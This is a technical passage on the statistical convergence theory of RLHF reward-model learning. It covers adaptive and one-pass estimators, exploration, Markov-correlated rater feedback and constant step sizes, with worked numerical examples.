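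When earlier answers determine later queries, the average answer can be biased even though the summed noise still has an expected value of zero. Suppose raters are evenly split between A and B. An algorithm asks one rater, stops if the answer is A, and otherwise asks a second rater. The share of answers for A is 1 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4, and 0 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is 0.625 instead of 0.5. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the summed deviations from 0.5 in the same three cases are 0.5, 0 and −1, and their expected value is zero. Convergence proofs use this sum, but confidence intervals must also account for the biased average, so the usual formulas for independent comparisons do not apply automatically. Lu and colleagues prove that their estimates are asymptotically normal even though earlier estimates determine which pairs come next, which justifies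 confidence intervals for large samples. Their algorithm first mixes random pairs with the current favourites, then exploits what it has learned. Its average regret per round falls like 1/√T.

The convergence proof needs a new target. For independent data it measured the distance to θ∞, the zero of the penalised mean field, but θ∞ depends on the mix of pairs, and an adaptive algorithm keeps changing that mix. The true weights θ⋆ do not have this problem, because the average unpenalised update is zero there for every pair. So let D(k) = ‖θ(k) − θ⋆‖², drop the penalty, and keep the parameters bounded by projecting them onto a ball that contains θ⋆, which never increases D. Expanding the square as before gives

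E[D(k+1) | past] ≤ D(k) − (2α(k)/κ) (θ(k) − θ⋆)·M(k)(θ(k) − θ⋆) + α(k)²Z².

Here 1/κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the allowed reward gaps, Z bounds the length of z, and M(k) = E[z(k)z(k)ᵀ | past] measures how strongly the next comparison is expected to test each direction of feature space. If M(k) is at least some γ > 0 in every direction, the middle term is at most −(2γα(k)/κ) D(k), and the Robbins–Siegmund theorem again gives convergence to θ⋆ with probability one.

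### Directions that no comparison covers

The condition on M(k) concerns coverage, the extent to which the comparisons span the feature space. It can fail even when every label is fresh. If an algorithm settles on pairs whose feature difference is a multiple of (2, −1), then M(k) is zero in the direction (1, 2), and more labels do not change an error in that direction.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume the same lower bound γ for every pair of policies that their algorithm can reach. This assumption is demanding, since γ cannot exceed 1/d when feature differences have length at most 1, where d is the number of features. As training succeeds, the policy also concentrates on fewer responses, so the two it produces for a prompt tend to be similar, which shrinks z and makes the condition harder to meet.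 To address poor coverage, their algorithm adds an exploration bonus that is larger for pairs that differ in directions the earlier comparisons rarely probed.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that exploration can also fail, using an example with three responses. A has reward 1, while B and C have reward 0. The algorithm they examine, VPO, adds a bonus for optimistic reward models and measures rewards relative to a fixed policy that mostly gives A. If the first comparison is between B and C, the gaps between these two and A remain uncertain, so the bonus shifts the policy toward B and C. VPO draws both responses from its current policy, so it compares B with C again and learns nothing about A.

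With probability at least 4/(9e), or about 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the optimum for exp(r/β)/2 rounds. Here r is the largest reward allowed, and β is the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference policy (the model before reinforcement learning). For r = 1 and β = 0.02, a value Li and Yan cite as typical of InstructGPT, that is about 2.6 × 10²¹ rounds.

Always comparing the current policy with the reference policy does not help if the reference mostly gives bad responses. The current policy then wins nearly every comparison, and the labels cannot separate its good responses from its very good ones. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. For a finite set of responses and no prompts, they prove a regret bound of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T when β is small. The constants in the bound grow only polynomially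 in the reward range and the other problem parameters.

### A reward model that reads each label once

Adaptive querying is computationally demanding with the standard estimator, maximum likelihood, which minimises the total log-loss on all comparisons so far. An algorithm that uses the current estimate to pick the next pair has to refit after every label, and each refit takes longer than the last. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025; revised and retitled from *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*) replaces the refit with a single step that uses only the newest comparison and a running summary of the rest.

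The step begins with the gradient of the log-loss on the new label,

g(k) = (σ(z(k)·θ(k)) − y(k)) z(k),

which is the direction of the ordinary reward update with its sign reversed. The summary is a matrix of accumulated curvature,

A(k) = λI + Σ_{i<k} σ′(z(i)·θ(i+1)) z(i)z(i)ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) is the slope of the logistic curve. Each past comparison contributes its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of its log-loss, evaluated at the parameters the algorithm reached after seeing that label. For the current step the algorithm adds a provisional term for the new pair, Ã(k) = A(k) + η σ′(z(k)·θ(k)) z(k)z(k)ᵀ, and moves to

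θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η Ã(k)⁻¹ g(k).

If the result lies outside the allowed set, the algorithm projects it back, measuring distance with Ã(k). It then adds the new pair's curvature at θ(k+1) to the running matrix and discards the comparison. This is a form of online mirror descent, which trades off the newest loss against a distance from the current parameters. Here the distance for a parameter change v is ‖v‖ = √(v·Ã(k)v), which penalizes movement more in directions that earlier comparisons have already determined.

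The number η stays constant, but the growing matrix shrinks the updates separately in each direction. Take the pair from the first example, with z = (2, −1), θ = (1, 0.5) and a predicted probability of 0.818 for A, and let η = λ = 1. If the first rater chooses B, θ moves by −0.468z. After 100 comparisons of the same pair with the same curvature, an equally surprising answer moves θ by only −0.011z. A first comparison with z = (1, 2), which is at right angles to all the others, would still produce a full-sized step.

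The proof compares the loss at θ⋆ with the loss at θ(i+1), but θ(i+1) already depends on label i, so the difference does not have mean zero given the past. Li and colleagues therefore introduce an intermediate forecast for label i, which averages predictions over parameters scattered around θ(i) and so uses only information available before the rater answered. They use the martingale argument to bound the gap between θ⋆ and the forecast, and the geometry of the update to bound the gap between the forecast and θ(i+1).

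The computation per label does not grow with the number of earlier labels, but it does grow with d. For 4,096 features the matrix has nearly 17 million entries, so the implementation never forms it. Instead, it approximates Ã(k)⁻¹g(k) with three steps of the conjugate gradient method, which requires only products of the matrix with vectors.

### The constant κ and the bounds

When B and L limit the lengths of the weights and the features, no reward gap exceeds 2BL. The slope σ′(u) = 1/(2 + e^u + e^(−u)) then gives the earlier bound on κ, 2 + exp(2BL) + exp(−2BL), which is about 405 for BL = 3. At the largest allowed gap, 6, a win has probability 0.9975 under the model, and a label carries about a hundredth of the information about the gap that it would carry at a tie.

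Li and colleagues also computed κ during training and found 172 ± 85. A κ of 172 corresponds to a reward gap of about 5.1 and a predicted probability of 0.994.

Their bounds stand beside earlier ones for maximum likelihood as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Quantity | Maximum likelihood | One-pass estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Error in θ | κ√d | √(κd) |
| Shortfall after T actively chosen comparisons | d√(κ/T) | d√(κ/T) |
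| Regret over T rounds of deployment | dκ√T | d√(κT) |
| Computing time for T adaptive rounds | T² log T | T |
| Storage | T | constant |

The error in the first row is a weighted distance, √(v·Vv), where v = θ(k) − θ⋆ and V is λI plus the sum of all zzᵀ. It weights errors more heavily in well-covered directions. The one-pass bound is smaller by a factor √κ, about 20 for κ = 405, because the matrix A(k) weights each comparison by its own slope instead of using the worst slope for all of them. These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound for one estimator does not prove that the other performs worse.

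The bound on the shortfall in the second row needs no coverage assumption, because the algorithm's own queries provide the coverage. It queries the pair with the largest uncertainty, √(z·A(k)⁻¹z). Each query adds curvature in the direction it probes, so no direction can stay uncertain for long, and the squared uncertainties sum to at most order κd log T over T rounds. The average uncertainty is then of order √(κd/T), up to logarithms, and multiplying by the estimator's error of √d in the A(k) distance gives d√(κ/T). In deployment, the algorithm first discards every response unlikely to be the best, then queries the most uncertain pair among those left.

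None of these results guarantees an accurate estimate of every weight in a run of realistic length. With d = 4,096, κ = 172 and the most favourable coverage, γ = 1/d, the one-pass bound on the squared error in θ is κd/(γk), which drops below 1 only after about 3 billion comparisons. For the plain reward update with steps κ/(γk), the corresponding bound is κ²/(γ²k), which drops below 1 only after about 500 billion. Regret bounds are more useful here because they ignore errors that do not affect the policy.

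Changing what counts as a loss can also weaken the dependence on κ. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* presents SE-POPO, an algorithm whose sample complexity grows polynomially with the reward range, whereas that of earlier online methods grew exponentially. Zhang and colleagues describe this line of work as optimising preference regret, the shortfall in the probability of winning a comparison. A response whose reward exceeds its rival's by 6 instead of 7 loses one unit of reward but only 0.0016 in the probability of winning.

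### The Llama-3 experiment

Li and colleagues tested the estimator on a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the 4,096 outputs of its last layer as features. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts. Each method could select 6,400 comparisons for training, and the results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Training time |
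|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, random pairs | 69.5% ± 0.5 | 4,876 s |
| Maximum likelihood, uncertain pairs | 69.8% ± 0.4 | 4,982 s |
| One-pass, random pairs | 69.0% ± 0.6 | 1,456 s |
| One-pass, uncertain pairs | 70.4% ± 0.3 | 1,489 s |

The time saving is large and clear, but the differences in accuracy are about the size of the variation between runs. The one-pass estimator's advantage over maximum likelihood shrank when both used the Adam optimiser, which already adapts the step size for each parameter. The revised paper adds experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a second dataset.

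The experiment provides little evidence about human raters. The preferences in UltraFeedback derive from scores that GPT-4 gave before the experiment began, so no label could respond to fatigue, to the order of questions or to the model in training. With L = 1, B = 3 and d = 4,096, the theorem also prescribes a λ of about 2.1 million, far larger than the damping of at most 0.8 used in the experiments. Each comparison then adds at most 1 to the matrix in any direction, so the prescribed λ would outweigh all the data for the first 2 million labels. The theorem further assumes that the features stay fixed. Another experiment trained all the parameters of a smaller reward model, where the features change, and its results were comparable to maximum likelihood, but no bound covers that case.

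### Policies that improve their own coverage

Some algorithms need no exploration bonus, because the policy's ordinary randomness supplies coverage. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple algorithm that fits the preferences by maximum likelihood, adopts the policy that would be optimal if the fit were exact, and compares a response from that policy with one from the reference policy. The objective includes a penalty with weight 1/η for moving away from the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, this penalty keeps the probability of every response between exp(−η) and exp(η) times its probability under the reference policy. The policy therefore never stops giving any response that the reference policy gives, and the regret grows only like log T.

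The guarantee is strong when η is small. Their bound for general preferences, which need not follow from any reward, contains a factor exp(η). This factor is 7.4 for η = 2 and about 5 × 10²¹ for η = 50, which corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.02. The lower bound of Li and Yan also comes from an exponential factor, since their policy falls into the trap because it gives the best response with probability at most exp(−r/β). A policy can thus give every response a nonzero probability and still fail to sample one of them in any practical amount of time.

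Coverage may also improve during training. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) measure how poorly the sampling policy covers the target policy by the smallest C for which the target's feature variance is at most C times the sampler's in every direction. They study a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, and draw each new batch from the latest policy. If a batch is large enough, the next policy is closer to the target, where coverage is better. The next batch is therefore more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round.

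They calculate that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of C log(1/ε) comparisons, while a learner restricted to responses from the initial policy needs C/ε² in the worst case. For C = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, these are about 30,000 and 4 million, ignoring other factors. The logarithmic rate cannot hold for arbitrarily small errors, because one binary label carries limited information about a reward gap and every method eventually needs on the order of 1/ε² labels. Fresh sampling avoids multiplying that number by C. The proof also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly in every round, however much the responses have changed.

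### A test for fresh labels

Whether a stream of feedback belongs to this case depends on one question: given the history and the comparison, does the label's expected value depend on anything except the comparison? In symbols, the requirement is

E[y(k) | history, pair] = σ(z(k)·θ⋆).

The requirement does not involve the rule for choosing pairs, so a developer may use any rule that fixes the pair before the answer arrives. But the history includes the rater's identity and earlier answers, so a long run of labels from one rater can violate the requirement.

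A developer can test this without knowing θ⋆ by inserting the same few pairs at random points in many sessions and grouping the answers by what came just before, such as the previous label or the number of comparisons already done. With 2,000 answers in each of two groups, a difference of 5 percentage points is about three standard errors. The test would easily detect the rater who switches between alert and tired, whose probability of choosing the better response differs by 18 percentage points depending on their previous state.

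## Serially correlated feedback with shrinking step sizes

Labels affected by a rater's mood fail the test for fresh labels, because the mood changes the expected answer to a given pair for many labels in a row. Reward updates can still converge to θ∞ if the effects of the mood cancel over time. The theorems for this case assume that the reward model does not influence the mood, though the previous mood or the last prompt may. If the learner does influence the mood, a different analysis is needed, such as the one Karmakar (2020) develops in *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise*.

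Let S(k+1) contain everything except θ(k) that determines update k: the rater, the mood, the pair and the answer. If pairs arrive at random and each answer depends only on the pair, the rater and the mood, these states form a Markov chain. The update is

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + α(k) H(θ(k), S(k+1)),

and the mean field h(θ) averages H(θ, s) over the chain's stationary distribution. The noise in one update is Δ(k+1) = H(θ(k), S(k+1)) − h(θ(k)).

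### The Poisson equation

The standard proof replaces the disturbance in one update by the total disturbance still to come. For fixed θ and a starting state s, define

ν(θ, s) = Σ_{t≥0} E[H(θ, S(t)) − h(θ) | S(0) = s].

The sum is finite if the chain forgets its starting state geometrically fast. Its first term is H(θ, s) − h(θ), and the rest is the expected value of ν at the next state, written (Pν)(θ, s). Therefore

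H(θ, s) − h(θ) = ν(θ, s) − (Pν)(θ, s),

which is the Poisson equation. Blaser and Zhang (2024), in *Asymptotic and Finite Sample Analysis of Nonexpansive Stochastic Approximations with Markovian Noise*, give a short version of the next step, which Métivier and Priouret introduced in the 1980s. Set θ = θ(k) and s = S(k+1), then add and subtract ν(θ(k), S(k+2)) and ν(θ(k+1), S(k+2)):

Δ(k+1) = [ν(θ(k), S(k+2)) − (Pν)(θ(k), S(k+1))]

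 + [ν(θ(k), S(k+1)) − ν(θ(k+1), S(k+2))]

 + [ν(θ(k+1), S(k+2)) − ν(θ(k), S(k+2))].

The first bracket is a martingale difference because, given everything up to S(k+1), the expected value of ν(θ(k), S(k+2)) is (Pν)(θ(k), S(k+1)). This step requires that the learner not influence the chain, so that the transition probabilities are the same for every θ.

The second bracket telescopes. It has the form T(k+1) − T(k+2), with T(k+1) = ν(θ(k), S(k+1)), so most of it cancels against its neighbours. The step sizes prevent exact cancellation, but rearranging the sum from update n to update K − 1 gives

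Σ α(k)[T(k+1) − T(k+2)] = α(n)T(n+1) − α(K−1)T(K+1) − Σ [α(k) − α(k+1)] T(k+2),

where the last sum runs from n to K − 2. If the length of ν never exceeds B and the steps decrease, the total is at most 2α(n)B, however many updates follow. It goes to zero as n grows.

The third bracket comes from the change in θ during one update. That change has order α(k), and ν varies smoothly with θ, so the bracket also has order α(k). Multiplying it by the step size gives a term of order α(k)², which the original convergence proof already allows.

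To complete that proof for the penalised reward update, add a correction to the squared distance D(k):

G(k) = D(k) + 2α(k) (θ(k) − θ∞)·ν(θ(k), S(k+1)).

The correction accounts in advance for the push that the current mood will give. Expanding D(k+1) as before and substituting the Poisson equation yields

E[G(k+1) | history up to S(k+1)] ≤ G(k) − 2λα(k)D(k) + Cα(k)²,

for some constant C, provided α(k) − α(k+1) is at most of order α(k)². Because θ(k) and ν are bounded, the correction has order α(k). It disappears in the limit, and the Robbins–Siegmund theorem again gives D(k) → 0 with probability one.

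In *Concentration of General Stochastic Approximation Under Heavy-Tailed Markovian Noise*, Agrawal, Maguluri and Zubeldia (2026) also build their proof on a distance corrected by a solution to Poisson's equation. They point out that under Markov noise the expected error can rise from one step to the next. If θ(k) is already too high and the rater is in a mood that pushes it higher, the next update will probably increase the error, so a proof that requires the expected error to fall at every step cannot work.

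### A rater with two moods

Suppose one weight measures the value of length. The rater's mood adds c to this weight's update when the rater is relaxed and subtracts c when the rater is in a hurry. After each label the mood switches with probability 0.05, so it lasts 20 labels on average. The correlation between successive moods is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and between moods t labels apart it is 0.9^t. The chain's mixing time is seven labels, because its total variation distance from the stationary distribution, 0.5 × 0.9^t, first drops below 1/4 at t = 7.

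In the relaxed mood, the Poisson solution is c(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10c. In the hurried mood it is −10c. To check the equation, note that a relaxed rater has an expected next value of 0.95 × 10c − 0.05 × 10c = 9c, and 10c − 9c = c. The martingale difference is 10c − 9c = c if the relaxed mood continues and −10c − 9c = −19c if it ends. Its variance is

0.95 × c² + 0.05 × 361c² = 19c².

Independent moods would have variance c². Adding up the autocovariances gives the same factor, 1 + 2(0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 19. Borkar, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the two calculations agree in general and that this long-run variance determines the accuracy of the averaged parameters. If the step size is k^(−η) with η strictly between 1/2 and 1, the average of θ(1), …, θ(n) has a variance close to the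 long-run variance divided by n and by the squared slope of the mean field at the solution. The learner therefore needs about 1,900 labels to estimate the weight as precisely as it could from 100 labels with independent moods.

In practice the mood is only part of the noise. Suppose the rater chooses the longer of two responses with probability 0.6 when relaxed and 0.4 when hurried, so that c = 0.1 for a length difference of 1. The variance of one label is then 0.25, with 0.01 from the mood and 0.24 from randomness that is independent across labels. Serial correlation multiplies only the mood's part by 19, so the long-run variance is 0.24 + 19 × 0.01 = 0.43, or 1.72 times that of independent labels. The mood's share of the variance rises from 4% for one label to 44% in the long run.

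### Thinning and interleaving

Keeping only one label in m makes successive labels less correlated but leaves fewer of them. Rotating among several raters keeps every label, but its effect depends on when the raters' moods change. The factors below apply to the part of the noise that comes from raters' moods, for a fixed total number of labels collected.

| Arrangement | Correlation between moods at one rater's successive kept labels | Variance relative to independent moods |
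|---|---|---|
| One rater, all labels | 0.9 | 19 |
| One rater, one label in 7 | 0.48 | 19.8 |
| One rater, one label in 20 | 0.12 | 25.5 |
| 20 raters in turn, moods change with each rater's own labels | 0.9 | 19 |
| 20 raters in turn, moods also change while others label | 0.12 | 1.28 |

Thinning reduces the correlation between the kept labels but does not make the estimate more accurate. The loss of accuracy is far greater when each label also has its own random error. In the example above, keeping one label in 20 raises the total variance per label collected from 0.43 to 5.06, because the learner discards 19 of every 20 labels that could have helped average out those errors.

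Interleaving reduces the long-run variance only if a rater's mood has time to change before their next turn. If a mood lasts for 20 of the rater's own labels, however long those take, interleaving spreads the same correlation over a longer stretch of the stream, and the factor stays at 19. Interleaving still reduces the variance over short stretches. The average mood across 20 labels from one rater has 11.1 times the variance it would have if the moods were independent, while for one label from each of 20 raters the factor is 1. Interleaving therefore prevents large swings in θ early on, when the steps are still big. Recruiting more raters for the same number of labels also lowers the factor. With 20,000 labels, it is 14.6 if each rater gives 40 and 4.3 if each gives five.

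Using every label helps less in the worst case. *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2020) studies linear regression in which a Markov chain generates the features. With T samples, d features and error variance σ², a prediction error of order σ²d/T is achievable if the label errors are independent. If they can depend on the features, no algorithm can guarantee better than order τσ²d/T, where τ is the mixing time. Keeping about one sample per mixing time reaches this limit up to logarithmic factors.

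Their two cases correspond to different problems in a preference log. When prompts arrive topic by topic but raters make independent errors, the ordering need not reduce accuracy, and Bresler and colleagues show that running several copies of the update in parallel achieves the better rate. When the reward model misjudges whole topics, its errors also cluster by topic, and the run may need τ times as many labels. Their results are for squared loss, so the exact bounds do not transfer to the logistic update.

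### Conditions to check

The chain must have a unique stationary distribution, which means that the long-run mix of raters, moods and prompts must not depend on the starting point. With finitely many states, it is enough that the chain can reach every state from every other. A strict rota makes the chain periodic because it returns to each rater at fixed intervals. For finite chains, Liu and colleagues need no further condition when the step size is proportional to 1/k, but their sufficient condition for larger steps excludes periodic chains. Assigning raters at random avoids this periodicity.

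The update must also be Lipschitz, meaning that a change in θ changes H by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The multiple may also vary along the chain if its average is finite. In the linear reward model, the multiple is Z²/4 + λ, where Z bounds the feature differences. This holds whatever the raters answer, so the condition constrains the features but not the raters.

The classical step sizes, a/(k+b)^η with 1/2 < η ≤ 1, also satisfy the conditions of both Borkar and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. These conditions require the steps to decrease gradually on a schedule fixed in advance. They exclude schedules that keep restarting at a large step, and optimisers such as Adam, whose effective steps depend on earlier gradients and therefore on earlier labels.

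Karmakar described verifiable conditions for stability under Markov noise as very hard to find, and many proofs instead projected the parameters back into a bounded set after each update. Borkar and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both removed the projection for updates with a single step-size schedule. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026) note this in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* and extend the result to coupled updates.

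Both proofs depend on how the mean field h behaves far from the origin. They require every solution of dθ/dt = h∞(θ) to converge to zero, where h∞(θ) is the limit of h(cθ)/c as c grows. In the penalised reward update, the labels contribute a bounded term, which vanishes as c grows after dividing by c, leaving h∞(θ) = −λθ. The condition therefore holds for any λ > 0. Without the penalty, h∞ is zero everywhere, so solutions stay where they start and the condition fails.

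For a finite chain of rater states, the theorem of Borkar and colleagues implies that the penalised update converges to θ∞ with probability one. Liu and colleagues assume less about the chain, allowing infinitely many states and unbounded noise. However, they require the difference between H(cθ, s)/c and its limit to be a function of c multiplied by a function of θ and s. The logistic term σ(c z·θ) does not factor in this way, so their theorem as stated does not apply to this update. The elementary bound on the length of θ still proves stability here.

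Blaser and Zhang's convergence result can be applied to the unpenalised update. It requires that a single full update never move two parameter vectors further apart, which the logistic update satisfies when it is scaled so that a full step is small enough. If a finite solution exists and the step-size exponent lies between 4/5 and 1, θ(k) converges with probability one to some zero of the mean field. Which zero it reaches can depend on the run, as in the single-pair example, which has a line of solutions. The guaranteed rate is slow. With an exponent of 0.85, the bound on the expected length of the mean field falls like k^(−0.075), so halving the bound takes about 10,000 times as many labels.

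The mean-square error can grow without bound even when almost every run converges. In an example by Borkar and colleagues, the length of a queue multiplies the parameter θ(n), which converges to zero with probability one. In simulations with a heavily loaded queue, √n·θ(n) exceeded 10²⁰ in about a fifth of the runs. For the reward update, bounded features and a finite set of rater states prevent the mean-square error from growing without bound.

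### Rates and the mixing time

The mixing time affects these bounds through the size of the Poisson solution. In *Almost Sure Convergence Rates and Concentration of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2024), the influence of the starting state decays like ϱ^t, and the bound on the bias from the chain contains a factor proportional to ϱ/(1 − ϱ). For the two-mood rater, ϱ is 0.9 and this ratio is 9. If the mood switched a tenth as often, ϱ would be 0.99 and the ratio would be 99. Slower mixing therefore increases the constant in the rate without changing the power of k.

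Qian and colleagues prove a convergence rate for individual runs. With step sizes proportional to k^(−η) and η between 2/3 and 1, the squared error falls faster than k^(−ζ) for every ζ below 3η/2 − 1. For η = 0.75, ζ can be almost 0.125, so reducing the squared error tenfold would take a hundred million times as many updates. The later theorem of Liu, Xie and Zhang raises the limit on ζ to 0.5 for the same step sizes, so the same reduction would take roughly a hundred times as many updates.

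Both rates take effect only after an unspecified number of updates, whereas a concentration bound holds at every update with a stated probability. Agrawal and colleagues prove one for finite chains and step sizes a/(k+b). In their analysis the decisive question is whether the noise grows with the parameters, because growing noise makes very large errors more likely. In the penalised reward update it does not grow, since one label can contribute at most Z to the update. Their theorem then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all k at once,

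‖θ(k) − θ∞‖² ≤ C log(k/δ)/k.

Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 at k = 20,000 increases the bound by only about a third. The constant C contains bounds on the Poisson solution (10c in the two-mood example) and on how fast that solution changes with θ.

The theorem also requires a large enough step. If the penalty is the only guaranteed pull towards θ∞, the constant a must exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the steps must be larger than 10/(k+b), and b must be large enough to keep the early steps small. To avoid this tuning, Borkar and colleagues recommend using larger steps, with η below 1, and averaging the parameters.

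### Machine-checked proofs

Errors in published convergence proofs are common enough to make formal verification worthwhile. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, lists a paper whose erratum withdrew a major result and a standard textbook whose second edition repaired a major gap in the first. Zhang used the proof assistant Lean 4 to verify almost-sure convergence under Markov noise for two reinforcement-learning algorithms that estimate future rewards, Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning.

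The verified theorems cover finite chains in which every state can reach every other and returns to a state do not follow a fixed period. The policy that generates the data is fixed, so the learner does not influence the chain. The step sizes are 1/(t+2)^η with η strictly between 2/3 and 1. Zhang also verified geometric mixing for finite chains, the special case of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem that the proofs need, and versions of the theorems for independent samples. Earlier formalisations in the proof assistants Coq and Isabelle covered Dvoretzky's theorem, a classical convergence result that cannot handle linear temporal-difference learning.

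Zhang's proof avoids the Poisson equation by grouping updates into blocks. Later blocks contain more labels but have a smaller total step size. Within a long block, the chain has time to approach its stationary distribution, so the block behaves like a single update with nearly centred noise. The remaining error is on the order of the square of the block's total step size. The restriction η > 2/3 comes from this construction. Proving in Lean that the expected value of a future update is a sum over transition probabilities took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project, even though the fact seems obvious.

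The verified algorithms do not include the logistic reward update. The framework should extend to it, because the update has the same recursive form and, with a penalty, its mean field satisfies the inequality that the general argument needs. Zhang did not formalise convergence rates, concentration bounds or chains that depend on the learner. In November 2025, Zhang judged that Lean's mathematical library had too little material on differential equations for the stability proofs of Borkar and colleagues and Liu and colleagues.

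### When the chain never mixes

For the estimate to converge to the population's view, the rater's identity must also mix. Suppose two raters each provide half the labels in the long run, and the stream switches between them with probability q after each label. The difference between their tastes then acts as a correlated disturbance, as a mood does. Its Poisson solution is 1/(2q) times the disturbance, and its long-run variance is (1 − q)/q times that of independent draws. This variance factor is 19 for q = 0.05 and 1,999 for q = 0.0005. At q = 0, the sum that defines ν diverges and the Poisson equation for the two-rater population has no solution.

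The updates still converge in that case, but to one rater's preferences instead of the population's. Suppose one rater picks the longer response 80% of the time and the other 40%, so that the population average is 60%. For a single pair and no penalty, the population's reward gap is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the first rater supplies every label, the fitted gap approaches 1.39, and if the second does, it approaches −0.41. Each rater has a separate stationary distribution, and all the theorems above can hold within it. The parameters settle as they would in a successful run, and more labels from the same rater only bring them closer to that rater's preferences.

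Long sessions nearly cause this failure. If a session ends with probability 1/400 after each label and a new rater from the population takes over, the chain still mixes, but the variance from differences in taste is multiplied by 799. If taste accounts for 5% of the variance, the overall factor is 0.95 + 0.05 × 799, or about 41. That is about twice the design effect of 21 for sessions of exactly 400 labels, because random session lengths put more of the labels into very long sessions.

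The step size then determines how many raters the latest parameters reflect. The simplest update moves an estimate towards each new label by a fraction α(k) of the difference. With α(k) = 1/(k+1), the estimate weights all labels equally. With α(k) = k^(−0.75), the step after 20,000 labels is about 1/1,700, so the estimate depends mainly on the last 1,700 labels, or roughly four raters. Averaging the parameters over the whole run restores the influence of earlier raters, and drawing a rater at random for each label avoids this dependence on a few raters.

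## Constant step sizes and drifting preferences

With a fixed step size α, the influence of new labels doesn't shrink over time, so the learner can keep following raters whose preferences change. *The Collusion of Memory and Nonlinearity in Stochastic Approximation With Constant Stepsize* (Huo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says fixed steps are also popular because they are easy to tune and make fast progress early on.

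The disadvantage is that θ(k) keeps fluctuating. At best its distribution converges, and its average generally differs from θ∞.

### A distribution instead of a point

With a constant step size, the parameters and the state of the rater together form a Markov chain. Huo and colleagues prove that this chain approaches a unique stationary distribution when the update is nonlinear and the data are Markovian. Earlier results allowed nonlinear updates or Markovian data, but not both. Their main example is logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which has the same form as the penalised reward update.

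The proof compares two runs that start from different parameters and receive the same labels. At each step, the slope of the update H determines how much closer the runs get. With independent data, that slope averages to the slope of the mean field, and with a linear update it does not depend on θ. When the data are Markovian and the update is nonlinear, the slope depends on both θ(k) and the current state, which are correlated because θ(k) depends on earlier states. Huo and colleagues show that this correlation has little effect if α times the mixing time is small. The distance to the stationary distribution then shrinks at least as fast as (1 − αμ)^(k/2), where μ is the minimum strength of the mean field's pull. For α = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, this bound halves about every 1,400 updates.

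However, the permitted steps are tiny. For μ = 0.1, the version of the theorem that projects the parameters into a ball requires α times the mixing time to be below about 0.0001. *The case for and against fixed step-size* (Lauand, Kontoyiannis and Meyn, 2025) gives a theorem that needs no projection. The penalised reward update meets its conditions if the rater states form a finite, aperiodic chain in which every state can be reached from every other. This theorem holds for every sufficiently small α but gives no numerical limit.

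Lauand and colleagues also derive the size of the fluctuations. For a single weight, the variance around θ∞ is about αV/(2|h′|), where V is the long-run variance of the noise and h′ is the slope of the mean field at θ∞. If the labels are fresh and follow the Bradley–Terry model, and there is no penalty, V equals |h′|, because σ(1 − σ) is both the variance of a label and the slope of the logistic curve. The standard deviation is then √(α/2), or 0.07 for α = 0.01. This holds for every weight that the comparisons provide information about, though weights tested by few pairs fluctuate more slowly.

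For very small steps, the fluctuations are nearly Gaussian, and *Steady-State Behavior of Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* gives explicit bounds on the error of the Gaussian approximation at a given step size.

### Three sources of average error

Huo and colleagues show that the average of θ under the stationary distribution is

E[θ] = θ∞ + α(b_m + b_n + b_c) + smaller terms,

where b_m comes from serial correlation, b_n from nonlinearity, and b_c from their interaction. The smaller terms are of order (ατ)^(3/2), where τ is the mixing time.

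For a single weight, the three terms have short formulas. Let r(s) be the expected sum of all earlier updates, evaluated at θ∞, given that the present state is s. This resembles the solution of the Poisson equation but runs backwards in time. A rater who is relaxed now was probably relaxed for the last several labels, so the weight has already moved by about αr(s) in the direction that this mood favours. With H and its slope H′ taken at θ∞, and h′ and h″ the first two derivatives of the mean field there,

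b_m = −E[H′r]/h′, b_n = h″E[H²]/(4h′²), b_c = h″E[Hr]/(2h′²).

To see the effect of nonlinearity, suppose raters independently choose A over B 80% of the time, so the correct reward gap is 1.386. The learned gap fluctuates, and because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, an upward fluctuation raises the predicted probability by less than an equal downward one lowers it. The updates balance only when the average prediction is 0.8, which requires an average gap slightly above 1.386. Here h′ = −0.16, h″ = 0.096 and E[H²] = 0.16, which gives b_n = 0.15.

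Now suppose the rater switches between two moods with probability 0.05 after each label, choosing A 90% of the time when relaxed and 70% when in a hurry. The overall rate is still 80%, so b_n does not change. But the moods make the gap fluctuate more widely, which raises the average error because of the curvature. Here r is +0.9 or −0.9, E[Hr] is 0.09, and b_c is 0.17. The interaction more than doubles the average error, to about 0.32α.

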